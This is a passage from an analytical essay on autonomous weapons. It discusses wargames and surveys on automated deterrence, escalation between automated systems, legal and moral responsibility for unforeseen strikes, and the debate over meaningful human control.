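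One wargame suggests how predictable restraint might invite an attack. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which people playing China separately faced two American councils, one human and the other GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now long outdated. GPT-4 mostly tried to limit the confrontation, and the China team attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands to prepare for invading Taiwan. The team backed down against the human council, which had decided not to use force to defend those islands but threatened force and escorted ships through a blockade.

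This was a single game. The people playing China were Americans, and the organisers had not fully separated them from the human council's discussions. Language models aren't reliably restrained either, as their behaviour in simulated nuclear crises shows.

### A survey on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more convincing (*Out of the Loop Again*, 2025; final version published in 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the weapons, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants then estimated how likely Russia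 was to use nuclear weapons and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack.

The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. The table shows how the automated threat changed respondents' answers.

| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking | Expected chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
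| 800 members of the public | up 12 points | lower | up 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, milder wording | higher | no clear change | higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament | no clear change, about 39% either way | down 9 points | no clear change |

The milder wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

The results for the public fit Schelling's argument about commitment fairly well. The results for the politicians are harder to explain, because the politicians were less willing to attack even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought voters would forgive them for backing down to a machine.

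The increase in expected accidents is also a problem for the threat. Schelling points out that a dog that threatens to bite trespassers may also bite people who don't trespass. In the probing example, let a be the chance that the machine strikes even if the enemy does nothing. Staying at home then costs him 30 × a on average, so he holds back only if

10 − 40p < −30a, or p > 0.25 + 0.75a

If a is 20%, the chance of a response has to be above 40%, rather than 25%, to deter him. In the first survey, automation raised the expected risk of crossing Putin's line by about 12 points and the expected risk of respecting it by about 13. By those figures, obeying an automated threat would have reduced Britain's risk no more than obeying an ordinary one. People might still have wanted to end the crisis quickly if they thought Russia would then switch the system off.

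The researchers randomly assigned the versions that people in the public samples read, so the difference in wording probably caused the difference in answers. But they told everyone that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and they also told those who read about the automated system that Russia had switched it on. In a real crisis, persuading the enemy of this might be the hardest part. The survey also measures what people say about an imaginary war, and it doesn't test whether a leader would hand over control. A leader who fears that an automated system could cause escalation may never turn it on. The Belfer Center at Harvard, for example, expects American leaders to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, partly because the weapons might cause escalation.

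The experiment also shows that an automated threat can serve an attacker as well as a defender. Schwartz and Horowitz note in War on the Rocks that such a system could protect an invasion by deterring anyone who wanted to help the victim.

### Autonomy settings as signals

Wargames can show what players do when they can choose how much control to hand over. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes one in which every side had autonomous forces. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, says in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that China was the dominant regional power in the game, and that the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it.

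Players in the wargame put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. A side that takes its officers out of the loop signals commitment because it has less room to back down. But greater autonomy also made the systems faster, and their speed led to unintended escalation, which Wong says people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another while nobody much cared, but people died in the game, and the first deaths made the crisis much more tense.

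RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For example, a captain might turn his ship away to calm things down, and the other side's software might classify the turn as a move into a firing position. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A possible reason comes from Schelling, who described American troops in Cold War Europe as a "trip wire", meant to convince the Russians that an attack would bring the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not. Drones would make a weaker trip wire because a government can lose one without feeling forced to respond.

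The game shows how a signal of resolve could turn into an accident, but not how often this would happen. RAND did not run a matching game without autonomous systems, and people might have escalated in that one too. Wong values games because they can raise possibilities people had not considered, and she cites Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

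### What players knew about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two 2023 games that were closer to an experiment. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. One received intelligence on how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other learned that Purple had such systems but not what they could do.

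In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly in type or severity, and the groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout the game. CSIS concludes that AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and argues that this counts against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

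That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could test only the effect of knowing about the AI. With so few players, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Purple State followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, so the games could not have produced a spiral in which each side reacted to the other. The players assumed that people would make the important decisions, so the games provide only limited evidence about weapons that act alone.

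Players' responses did differ significantly in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way to back down. Those who didn't know struck harder, though still without nuclear weapons. So being unpredictable to an enemy is risky, because the enemy may respond to uncertainty with more force.

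Some players also worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its software with outdated information, so that it might give worse advice. An army that cuts off its opponent's machines from current information may no longer be able to predict what they will do.

### How two predictable systems escalate

People can escalate a conflict out of mutual fear even when no software is involved. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. The paper examines whether such fears can reinforce each other even when both sides calculate rationally.

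Automated systems can spiral without any fear. Suppose that the armies on the west and east banks of a river each use software to decide how many drones to keep in the air. West's program flies 1.5 drones for every one it sees on the other side, and East's flies 0.8. East's program also opens fire if it sees more than 20, because its engineers thought that only an attack would involve so many. One morning East sends up 10 drones for an exercise:

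1. West's program sees 10 drones and sends up 15.
2. East's program raises its number to 12.
3. West's program raises its number to 18.
4. East's program raises its number to 14.
5. West's program raises its number to 21.
6. East's program classifies this as an attack and opens fire.

Both programs followed their rules exactly, and each side's engineers could have predicted their own program's response to any number of drones. But whether the numbers grow or fall depends on the product of the two multipliers. Here the product is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the numbers grow by about a fifth each time both sides react. If West's multiplier were 1.2, the product would be 0.96 and the numbers would slowly fall. East could test its own software perfectly and still not know which would happen, because it doesn't know West's multiplier.

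Something very similar happened on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Apparently, the first seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the second seller's, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. The higher price passed $23 million before somebody intervened.

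The speed of each side's reactions determines whether anyone can step in to stop an escalation. If each reaction takes ten seconds, six reactions can take the drones from an exercise to a battle in one minute. If officers made the same six decisions at one an hour, they would have about six hours to notice the pattern and telephone the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market soon recovered, helped by an exchange that automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but two armies have no similar institution above them that could pause a battle.

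One side can still slow its own system down. Suppose West's program may not fly more than 15 drones without an officer's approval. East's program then settles at 12, West's stays at 15, and nobody opens fire, even though East has not changed its program. Breaking Defense reports that experts reached a similar conclusion in a wargame about uncrewed ships and aircraft, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected or ignored them.

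The cap is a threshold that East could discover. It could then send up 30 drones, knowing that West's software would stop at 15. But an officer would then decide what West did next, and East couldn't be sure what she would choose.

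## Who is responsible when a machine's action was not foreseen

When two programs turn an exercise into a battle, as in the river example, each does exactly what its engineers wrote, yet nobody on either side predicted the result. If a stray round kills a ferryman, his family will want to know who is to blame, and everyone they ask may truthfully say they didn't foresee it. The fourth premise of the case for removing people is that more predictable force is easier to answer for. Many critics of autonomous weapons accept this link between predictability and responsibility, but they fear that nobody can fairly answer for a machine's action if nobody could have predicted it.

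### Robert Sparrow's argument

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap: a machine causes wrongful harm, and no person can fairly take the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned it into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge here. His argument runs as follows:

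1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sent it can't either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

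A weapon's programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army took on that risk by using it. If the weapon learns from experience, it may come to do things that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those things to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

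Sparrow thinks that holding the machine responsible would make sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but that wouldn't satisfy the soldiers' families. If the machine could suffer as people do, we would owe it the same concern as a human soldier, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

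The commander is the hardest case. Sparrow concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where whoever gives the order accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. In Sparrow's view, the commander escapes blame only if the machine really chooses its own targets, so that the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. Sparrow admits that the nature of this freedom "must remain somewhat mysterious".

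So unpredictability is much of the reason the programmers aren't responsible, but it isn't enough to clear the commander. A drone that attacks any truck with a long covered load makes no choices in Sparrow's sense, and by his account its commander remains responsible. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly argues that when weapons from a wide class of autonomous systems cause war crimes, at least one person is usually to blame. It grants that responsibility for some accidents is less clear, but argues that these accidents don't give armies a reason to prefer guns and missiles.

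Even for more advanced machines, Sparrow's analogy may count against him. He compares them to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear full blame. Yet most people blame adults more when the soldiers they send into battle are children. The International Criminal Court's first conviction was of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, for recruiting children and using them to fight, and prosecutors did not have to show that he could predict what each child would do.

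### What a court has to prove

A commander can be morally responsible for a death without having committed a crime. Criminal courts ask what the accused was thinking, and legal systems distinguish several degrees of fault. The table applies these degrees to an officer who approves a strike on a truck that turns out to be carrying irrigation pipe.

| Standard | What it means | The officer and the truck |
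|---|---|---|
| Intent | She means to hit a civilian, or knows that she will | She can see the pipe and approves the strike anyway |
| Recklessness | She sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason | She thinks it may well be pipe but doesn't check |
| Negligence | She misses a risk that a careful officer would have noticed | She approves without looking at the image |
| No fault required | Her knowledge and care make no difference | She checks carefully and is still wrong |

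The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains that for some crimes prosecutors may have to prove the accused knew that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". That is hard to prove if the accused used a learning system whose behaviour even its programmers couldn't predict. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that recklessness isn't enough.

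Other courts have set a lower standard for guilt. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and in 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word as including recklessness. The officer who thought the load might be pipe could therefore be convicted by one court and acquitted by another. Ordinary negligence doesn't meet either standard, but an army can punish it under its own rules. An American court martial, for example, can convict a negligent officer of dereliction of duty.

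A commander can also be guilty of crimes his subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, this applies if he knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Rethinking SLIC points out that this rule depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and a robot has no guilty mind. The rule may therefore not cover a commander who ignores warnings about a weapon, even though it looks well suited to his case because "should have known" comes close to negligence. For example, a commander who could go to prison under this rule for ignoring reports that a sergeant is shooting farmers may not if the reports are about a drone.

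### One wrongful strike, three arrangements

Suppose the drone destroys the pipe truck and kills the farmer driving it. If there was a human in the loop, an officer approved the strike because the software had labelled the pipes a launcher. If she honestly believed the label, she didn't intend to attack a civilian, and the International Criminal Court would have little basis for convicting her. If her orders gave her only 20 seconds to decide, whoever set that limit may deserve more blame than she does.

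*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that responsibility may sometimes be harder to divide when an officer and software make a decision together than when the software acts autonomously. This is plausible because investigators have to examine the software and also work out how much the officer relied on it, which she may not know herself. Keeping a person in the loop lets investigators identify someone who took part in the decision, but that person may not be the one at fault.

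With a human on the loop, the officer's possible offence is failing to stop the weapon. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. Whether letting that happen is a war crime depends partly on how the crime is defined. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person can ostensibly commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime consists in causing a result. The protocol's version requires death or serious injury, so failing to prevent a death might count, but the Rome Statute's version consists in directing an attack at civilians, which is hard to do by failing to act. Under either version, the officer must also have had a real chance to intervene. If the drone struck four seconds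 after the truck appeared on her display, she probably didn't.

A drone sent to find launchers with no human in the loop may hit a truck that nobody saw and kill a farmer. The commander who sent the drone didn't intend to kill the farmer, and he can't be guilty through a subordinate if only a machine was acting for him. The case against him depends on what he knew about the risk when he launched it.

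The state's legal position changes least when human roles change. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) describes state responsibility as collective, so it can be established without finding a single guilty person. A state can also break the law by failing to do something, such as reviewing a new weapon or training the troops who use it. But there must still be a breach, and governments haven't agreed which unforeseen effects of an autonomous weapon count as one. They also have no agreed standard for an adequate weapons review, and they needn't publish the results. A private programmer's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the programmer worked under the state's instructions or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

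Much of the discussion about responsibility is prediction, because nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025). Bo was answering Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen that gap. Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She thinks armies too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets. Heller's comparison is fair up to a point, but an existing gap is a poor reason to add more people who can each blame someone else for the error.

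### Foreseeing a rate but not a case

The out-of-the-loop commander didn't know that the drone would hit this truck. But suppose he knew from tests that it wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian vehicles it meets. If those errors are independent, then

Chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

where n is the number of civilian vehicles. On a long search in which the drone meets 100 of them, the chance is about 87%. On a short search of a smaller area, in which it meets only 2.5 on average, the chance is about 5%. The commander could then honestly say that he didn't expect anyone to die by mistake.

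But suppose he sends out 100 of these small missions. Together they meet about 250 civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is over 99%. He could be almost certain that at least one mission would go wrong, even though he didn't expect it of any particular one. If an inquiry looks at the missions one at a time, every death seems like bad luck, so it has to look at his decision to run all 100.

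This doesn't make the commander a murderer. A health minister who approves a vaccine may know that it will kill about one person in a million, and nobody accuses her of intending those deaths. She can explain why the benefits justified the risk, what evidence supported the figure and why no safer vaccine was available. The commander can answer the same questions about his 2%, even though he couldn't identify any of the trucks in advance.

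Someone can be accountable for a strike they didn't predict, but this requires a reliable error rate and some idea of what rate is acceptable, and armies may lack both. Bo notes that there is no agreement on how many errors would make an autonomous weapon unlawful in itself. It is also difficult to compare the weapon's error rate with people's when the statistics on people are missing. Bo adds that in medicine, people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans.

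An average can also mislead if the errors are correlated. The system with the hidden flaw averaged 20 mistakes per campaign but made around 118 in a bad one. A commander who had heard only the average could reasonably say that nobody had asked him to accept the risk of 118. He could properly answer for the system only if he knew that many errors can occur in the same campaign.

His responsibility also grows as reports come in, because one confirmed mistake gives him reason to expect more. He may be blameless for the first strike on a pipe truck, but if he hears about it and keeps flying, he has a much weaker excuse for the twentieth. If the drones finish all their attacks before anyone examines the first wreck, he gets no chance to reconsider, but he chose a pace that left no time for it.

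### Blame for using a weapon too soon

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road, but we still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drive to the pub and could have taken a taxi. Similarly, a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do may be to blame for using it before anyone understood it well enough. The case for blaming the commander gets stronger as the weapon gets less predictable. This reverses the responsibility gap argument, which treats unpredictability as a reason not to blame the commander.

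Bo expects courts to put less weight on whether the accused meant to cause harm and more on whether he could have foreseen and understood the risk. Wilson likewise ties genuine responsibility for an attack to being able to predict enough about the technology before using it. Wood thinks it may be enough to know when a simple autonomous weapon will fail.

However, the commander can only act on what other people tell him. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* says he needs essential information about how a system could fail, but not an engineer's knowledge of its code. The Army never taught its Patriot crews about the misclassifications seen in tests, so much of the blame for what followed arguably belongs to people who had read the test results but did not operate the system.

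There will still be cases where everyone took reasonable care. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* also warns that even a lower standard than intent would often fail to produce a conviction when people work closely with machines, because this changes what people notice and understand. For example, an officer who never realised that the label might be wrong didn't knowingly take a risk.

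### Accepting responsibility in advance

In the remaining cases, someone could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. For example, a general might accept responsibility for a drone fleet before its first flight, knowing it could do something nobody expected.

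A general who promises to answer personally for the drones' unforeseen actions has a strong reason to ask about test results, demand limits on where the drones fly, and refuse to sign off if the answers are poor. The promise must be voluntary and informed, or the general becomes a scapegoat.

But a person can agree to take the blame without being at fault. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, she doesn't become guilty of his crime. The general differs from the mother because he chose to use the drones, but that choice may already make him responsible without his signature. Lethal weapons raise a further objection. The general is gambling that nothing will go badly wrong, and if he loses, the farmer is killed without ever having agreed to the risk. For this reason, some defenders of accepting responsibility in advance would allow it only for weapons that are not meant to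 kill.

It is also unclear who would hold the general to his promise. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. People had watched his car for hours before deciding to attack it. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. If a military disciplines no one for a strike that people chose to carry out, it may not be much stricter when a machine does something unforeseen.

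If an army did enforce such promises, a general who risked his career whenever a drone killed a civilian, but risked nothing when his soldiers killed one, might refuse to use drones even if they would kill fewer civilians. Critics make the same argument about drug regulators, saying that people blame them for approving a dangerous drug but rarely notice the patients who died waiting for a good one.

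According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States argues in UN talks that commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon remain accountable. In March 2026 the United States proposed holding them to a standard of "good faith human judgement and care". This position rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle which of these people should answer for a given strike. A commander who trusted the 2% figure in good faith might meet the standard even if the figure was badly wrong.

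GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a German research institute, argues instead that when responsibility is divided among these same commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers, no one can be held legally guilty, because none of them understands or controls the system well enough. That may be true of criminal guilt for the whole attack, but several people can each be responsible for part of a failure. The British inquiry into the downed Tornado found many contributing causes.

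### Paying without proving fault

The farmer's family may need money more than a trial. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm in war without anyone having to prove a crime.

Liability without fault would also give armies a reason to improve weapons that already meet the legal standard. Suppose a state pays $500,000 for each wrongful strike and expects 20 in 1,000 engagements, or $10 million. A $3 million software fix that halved the errors would save it $5 million in payments. If the state paid only when someone was negligent, and courts considered a 2% error rate reasonable, it would owe nothing, so the fix would not save it any money.

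States sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. But relying on goodwill is risky, and that agreement came almost eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down the plane. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* finds obstacles to accountability for fully autonomous weapons under both civil and criminal law, and doubts that liability would necessarily deter future harm or give victims justice. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Sparrow thinks a victim's family deserves to know who made the decision and why, which they wouldn't learn from a payment alone.

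### Blame falls on the nearest person

Lawyers worry that nobody will take the blame, but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that it will fall on the wrong person, the operator. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Bo cites her finding that people kept holding pilots responsible as automation took over more of the flying.

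In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

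The safety driver in the Uber self-driving car crash was clearly at fault, but so was the company. Federal investigators criticised Uber's poor safety culture, and the company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost never needs help. A person supervising an autonomous weapon "on the loop", able to intervene but not approving each action, is in much the same position. Just Security notes that operators may have less control over a weapon than the people who designed or deployed it.

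Experiments suggest that the public divides blame in a similar way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. By analogy, when software mislabels a pipe and an officer fails to notice, the public might blame the software too little.

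In a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019), participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Of those asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51% for the drone. Among participants who made moral judgements, more than 80% thought the agent should launch the strike, whichever agent they read about. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they more readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his decision.

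Hellström (2012), in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, expected people to blame robots more as the robots became more autonomous. Experiments by Caleb Furlough and colleagues on human-robot teams support this: participants blamed robots described as autonomous almost as much as they blamed people. If the same is true of weapons, the public might blame a more autonomous drone instead of its makers. However, the participants were ordinary people reacting to short stories, and a judge with months of evidence might decide differently.

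Investigators can also test whether an operator deserves the blame. Aviation safety specialists use a substitution test to judge whether other competent people would have done the same thing in the same situation. An army could show 20 officers the display that the original officer saw and give them the same number of seconds to decide. If 18 of them also let the drone attack the pipe truck, punishing the original officer would do little to prevent the next mistake, and investigators should look instead at whoever designed the display and set the pace. The army would need to have kept the recordings and to let someone outside the chain of command see them.

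## Meaningful human control and the rules states are debating

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules that would apply before anyone launches a weapon, unlike an investigation, which can judge an operator's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Much of that discussion has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase the NGO Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The demand is that people have enough understanding of a weapon, enough time and enough power over it for its effects to count as their decisions.

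### Three versions of control

Roff and Moyes argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, that the demand for meaningful human control rests on two ideas. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because of a computer prompt, without understanding what is going on, isn't really in control. Under the second idea, an overloaded officer who approves whatever her software recommends does not have meaningful control.

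Roff and Moyes then list what control requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It works as intended within known limits, fails safely when it breaks, and lets its operator find out why it acted.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology, and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while her information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
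- Someone will answer for the result, and so will the organisations that produced the weapon.

Predictability is on this list, but Roff and Moyes don't think engineers can provide it on their own. A weapon's behavior also depends on where people use it, so Roff and Moyes want every weapon to come with limits on where it may operate.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more abstract definition, adapted from a theory of free will about when an action is truly a person's own. In their account, people control a system if it meets two conditions. The "tracking" condition is that the system responds to people's reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition is that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly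 hold her responsible for it.

Having a hand on the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. A general far from the front can still control his troops if they act on his reasons. A driver who has fallen asleep holding the wheel does not meet the conditions, because her car no longer responds to her reasons for going anywhere.

Predictability isn't one of the two conditions. A sergeant who calls off an attack because she finds a hospital at her target may surprise her general, but she is still acting on his reasons if he never wanted to hit a hospital. A drone that attacks every long covered load is easier to predict than the sergeant but responds to far fewer of the general's reasons. Tracing does require some predictability, since nobody can understand what a weapon is capable of without some idea of what it will do.

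In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) think people have three jobs in targeting: to stop a weapon that is about to do something wrong, to be someone a court can hold to account, and to make sure a moral agent makes the decision to use force. They argue that how much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and the setting. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, raises fewer concerns than a drone that searches for targets where civilians may appear.

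The British roboticist Noel Sharkey devised a scale of human control over attacks. At the highest level, a person picks the target and starts the attack. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets that software suggests. At the third, the software picks the target and the person approves or rejects it. At the fourth, the person has only a short time to veto the software's choice. At the lowest level, the software picks the target and attacks without human involvement.

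Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default, and allow less only for particular weapons and uses that states had agreed on internationally. They are cautious because weapons can behave unpredictably. British military doctrine held that anyone who knows an automatic weapon's rules can foresee everything it will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a weapon's behavior also depends on its surroundings, which are hard to predict in a city at war.

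### One drone under each version

Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles until it detects an enemy air-defence radar and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy NG works this way and can search for up to nine hours. The search area includes a small town, but at launch the only known radars are on hilltops. In the seventh hour, the enemy parks a mobile radar behind the town's school and switches it on, and the drone attacks it.

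The technology does well by Roff and Moyes' standards. The drone reacts to a known kind of signal, and everyone knows who launched it. It fails on information and timing, because the commander's picture of the area was seven hours old. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that something happens to make his assessment wrong. After T hours,

Chance that the assessment still holds = 0.95^T

This is about 97% after half an hour and 63% after nine hours. The commander could therefore fix most of the problem by launching the drone for half an hour at a time and checking the area again before each flight. Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system" or "process" as well as by a person, so a timer that ended the flight might count.

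The tracking condition is harder to meet. The commander has a reason to destroy radars and a reason not to kill schoolchildren. The drone responds to the first reason, because it keeps searching if a radar goes silent, but not to the second, because nothing on board can tell a school from a hilltop. With a shorter flight, the drone is less likely to attack a school but still can't recognise one.

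The commander might answer that he is part of the system too, and that he kept the flight short to protect the children. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the response must come from the machine itself, which the definition doesn't specify. Tracing is simpler to judge. The drone passes if the commander has trained with it and knows he will have to answer for its attacks, and fails if it arrived last week and nobody has read its manual.

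Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require a person to be involved in choosing the radar behind the school, even if the flight were shortened, because the drone picks its own targets and states haven't agreed on an exemption for it. They use the Harpy NG as an example of a problematic weapon because it searches for so long and detects so little about what it finds. States might agree to exempt the same drone when it hunts warships' radars on the open sea.

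### Too vague or too strict

A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it would let commanders choose whichever interpretation suited them. Roff and Moyes accept that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to work out what they mean. They leave open whether people must control the weapon or the wider situation, whether engineers can program some of the control in advance, and whether every weapon must meet a minimum standard. European governments agree on the principle but approach it differently, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026).

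Amoroso and Tamburrini think the vagueness of "meaningful human control" has been useful. Diplomats had been stuck on how to define an autonomous weapon, and the phrase gave them something easier to discuss. The law of war also relies on other vague terms, such as "excessive" and "feasible", but that precedent isn't very reassuring because officers and legal experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are excessive.

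Another objection is that the phrase sets too high a standard. A 2026 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that some readings demand control that no existing weapon allows. History supports this. American bomber crews in the Second World War aimed and released their own bombs, yet the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. If control means knowing what each bomb will hit, the crews didn't have it. A gunner also can't call back a shell after firing it.

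One reply is that old weapons don't have to set the standard for new ones, and Roff and Moyes treat the role of current practice as an open question. A stronger reply is that a stray bomb and an autonomous weapon go wrong in different ways. Before a bombing raid, a commander who knows the aiming point can count the houses around it, but he can't count the houses around a target that a drone will choose seven hours later.

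The objection still applies to any rule that requires a person to be able to stop every attack until impact, because many guided missiles would violate it. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the American definition of an autonomous weapon already covers Britain's Brimstone missile in one of its modes, South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun and arguably landmines. Governments are unlikely to sign a treaty that would ban weapons they have used for decades.

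### Control of the mission

Some critics think that control of each shot is the wrong thing to ask for. In 2019 the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on analysts who studied it, planners who chose the weapon and lawyers who checked the plan. Asking only how much control the pilot has overlooks most of the people who made the decision.

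This accurately describes a planned strike on a building, but it fits the radar drone less well. The radar behind the school wasn't there when the drone took off, so nobody had studied it. Controlling the mission gives the commander control over individual strikes only to the extent that the mission limits what the drone can find.

The legal side of this dispute depends partly on what counts as one attack. Article 36 has called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". If a nine-hour flight is a single attack, the commander can say he exercised control by planning and launching it. But if every dive is a separate attack, he exercised much less control over the dive on the school.

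Holland Michel's demand for an active and engaged mind suggests a different test. An army would have to show that somebody had thought about the strike, and adding a kill switch would not be enough to do that.

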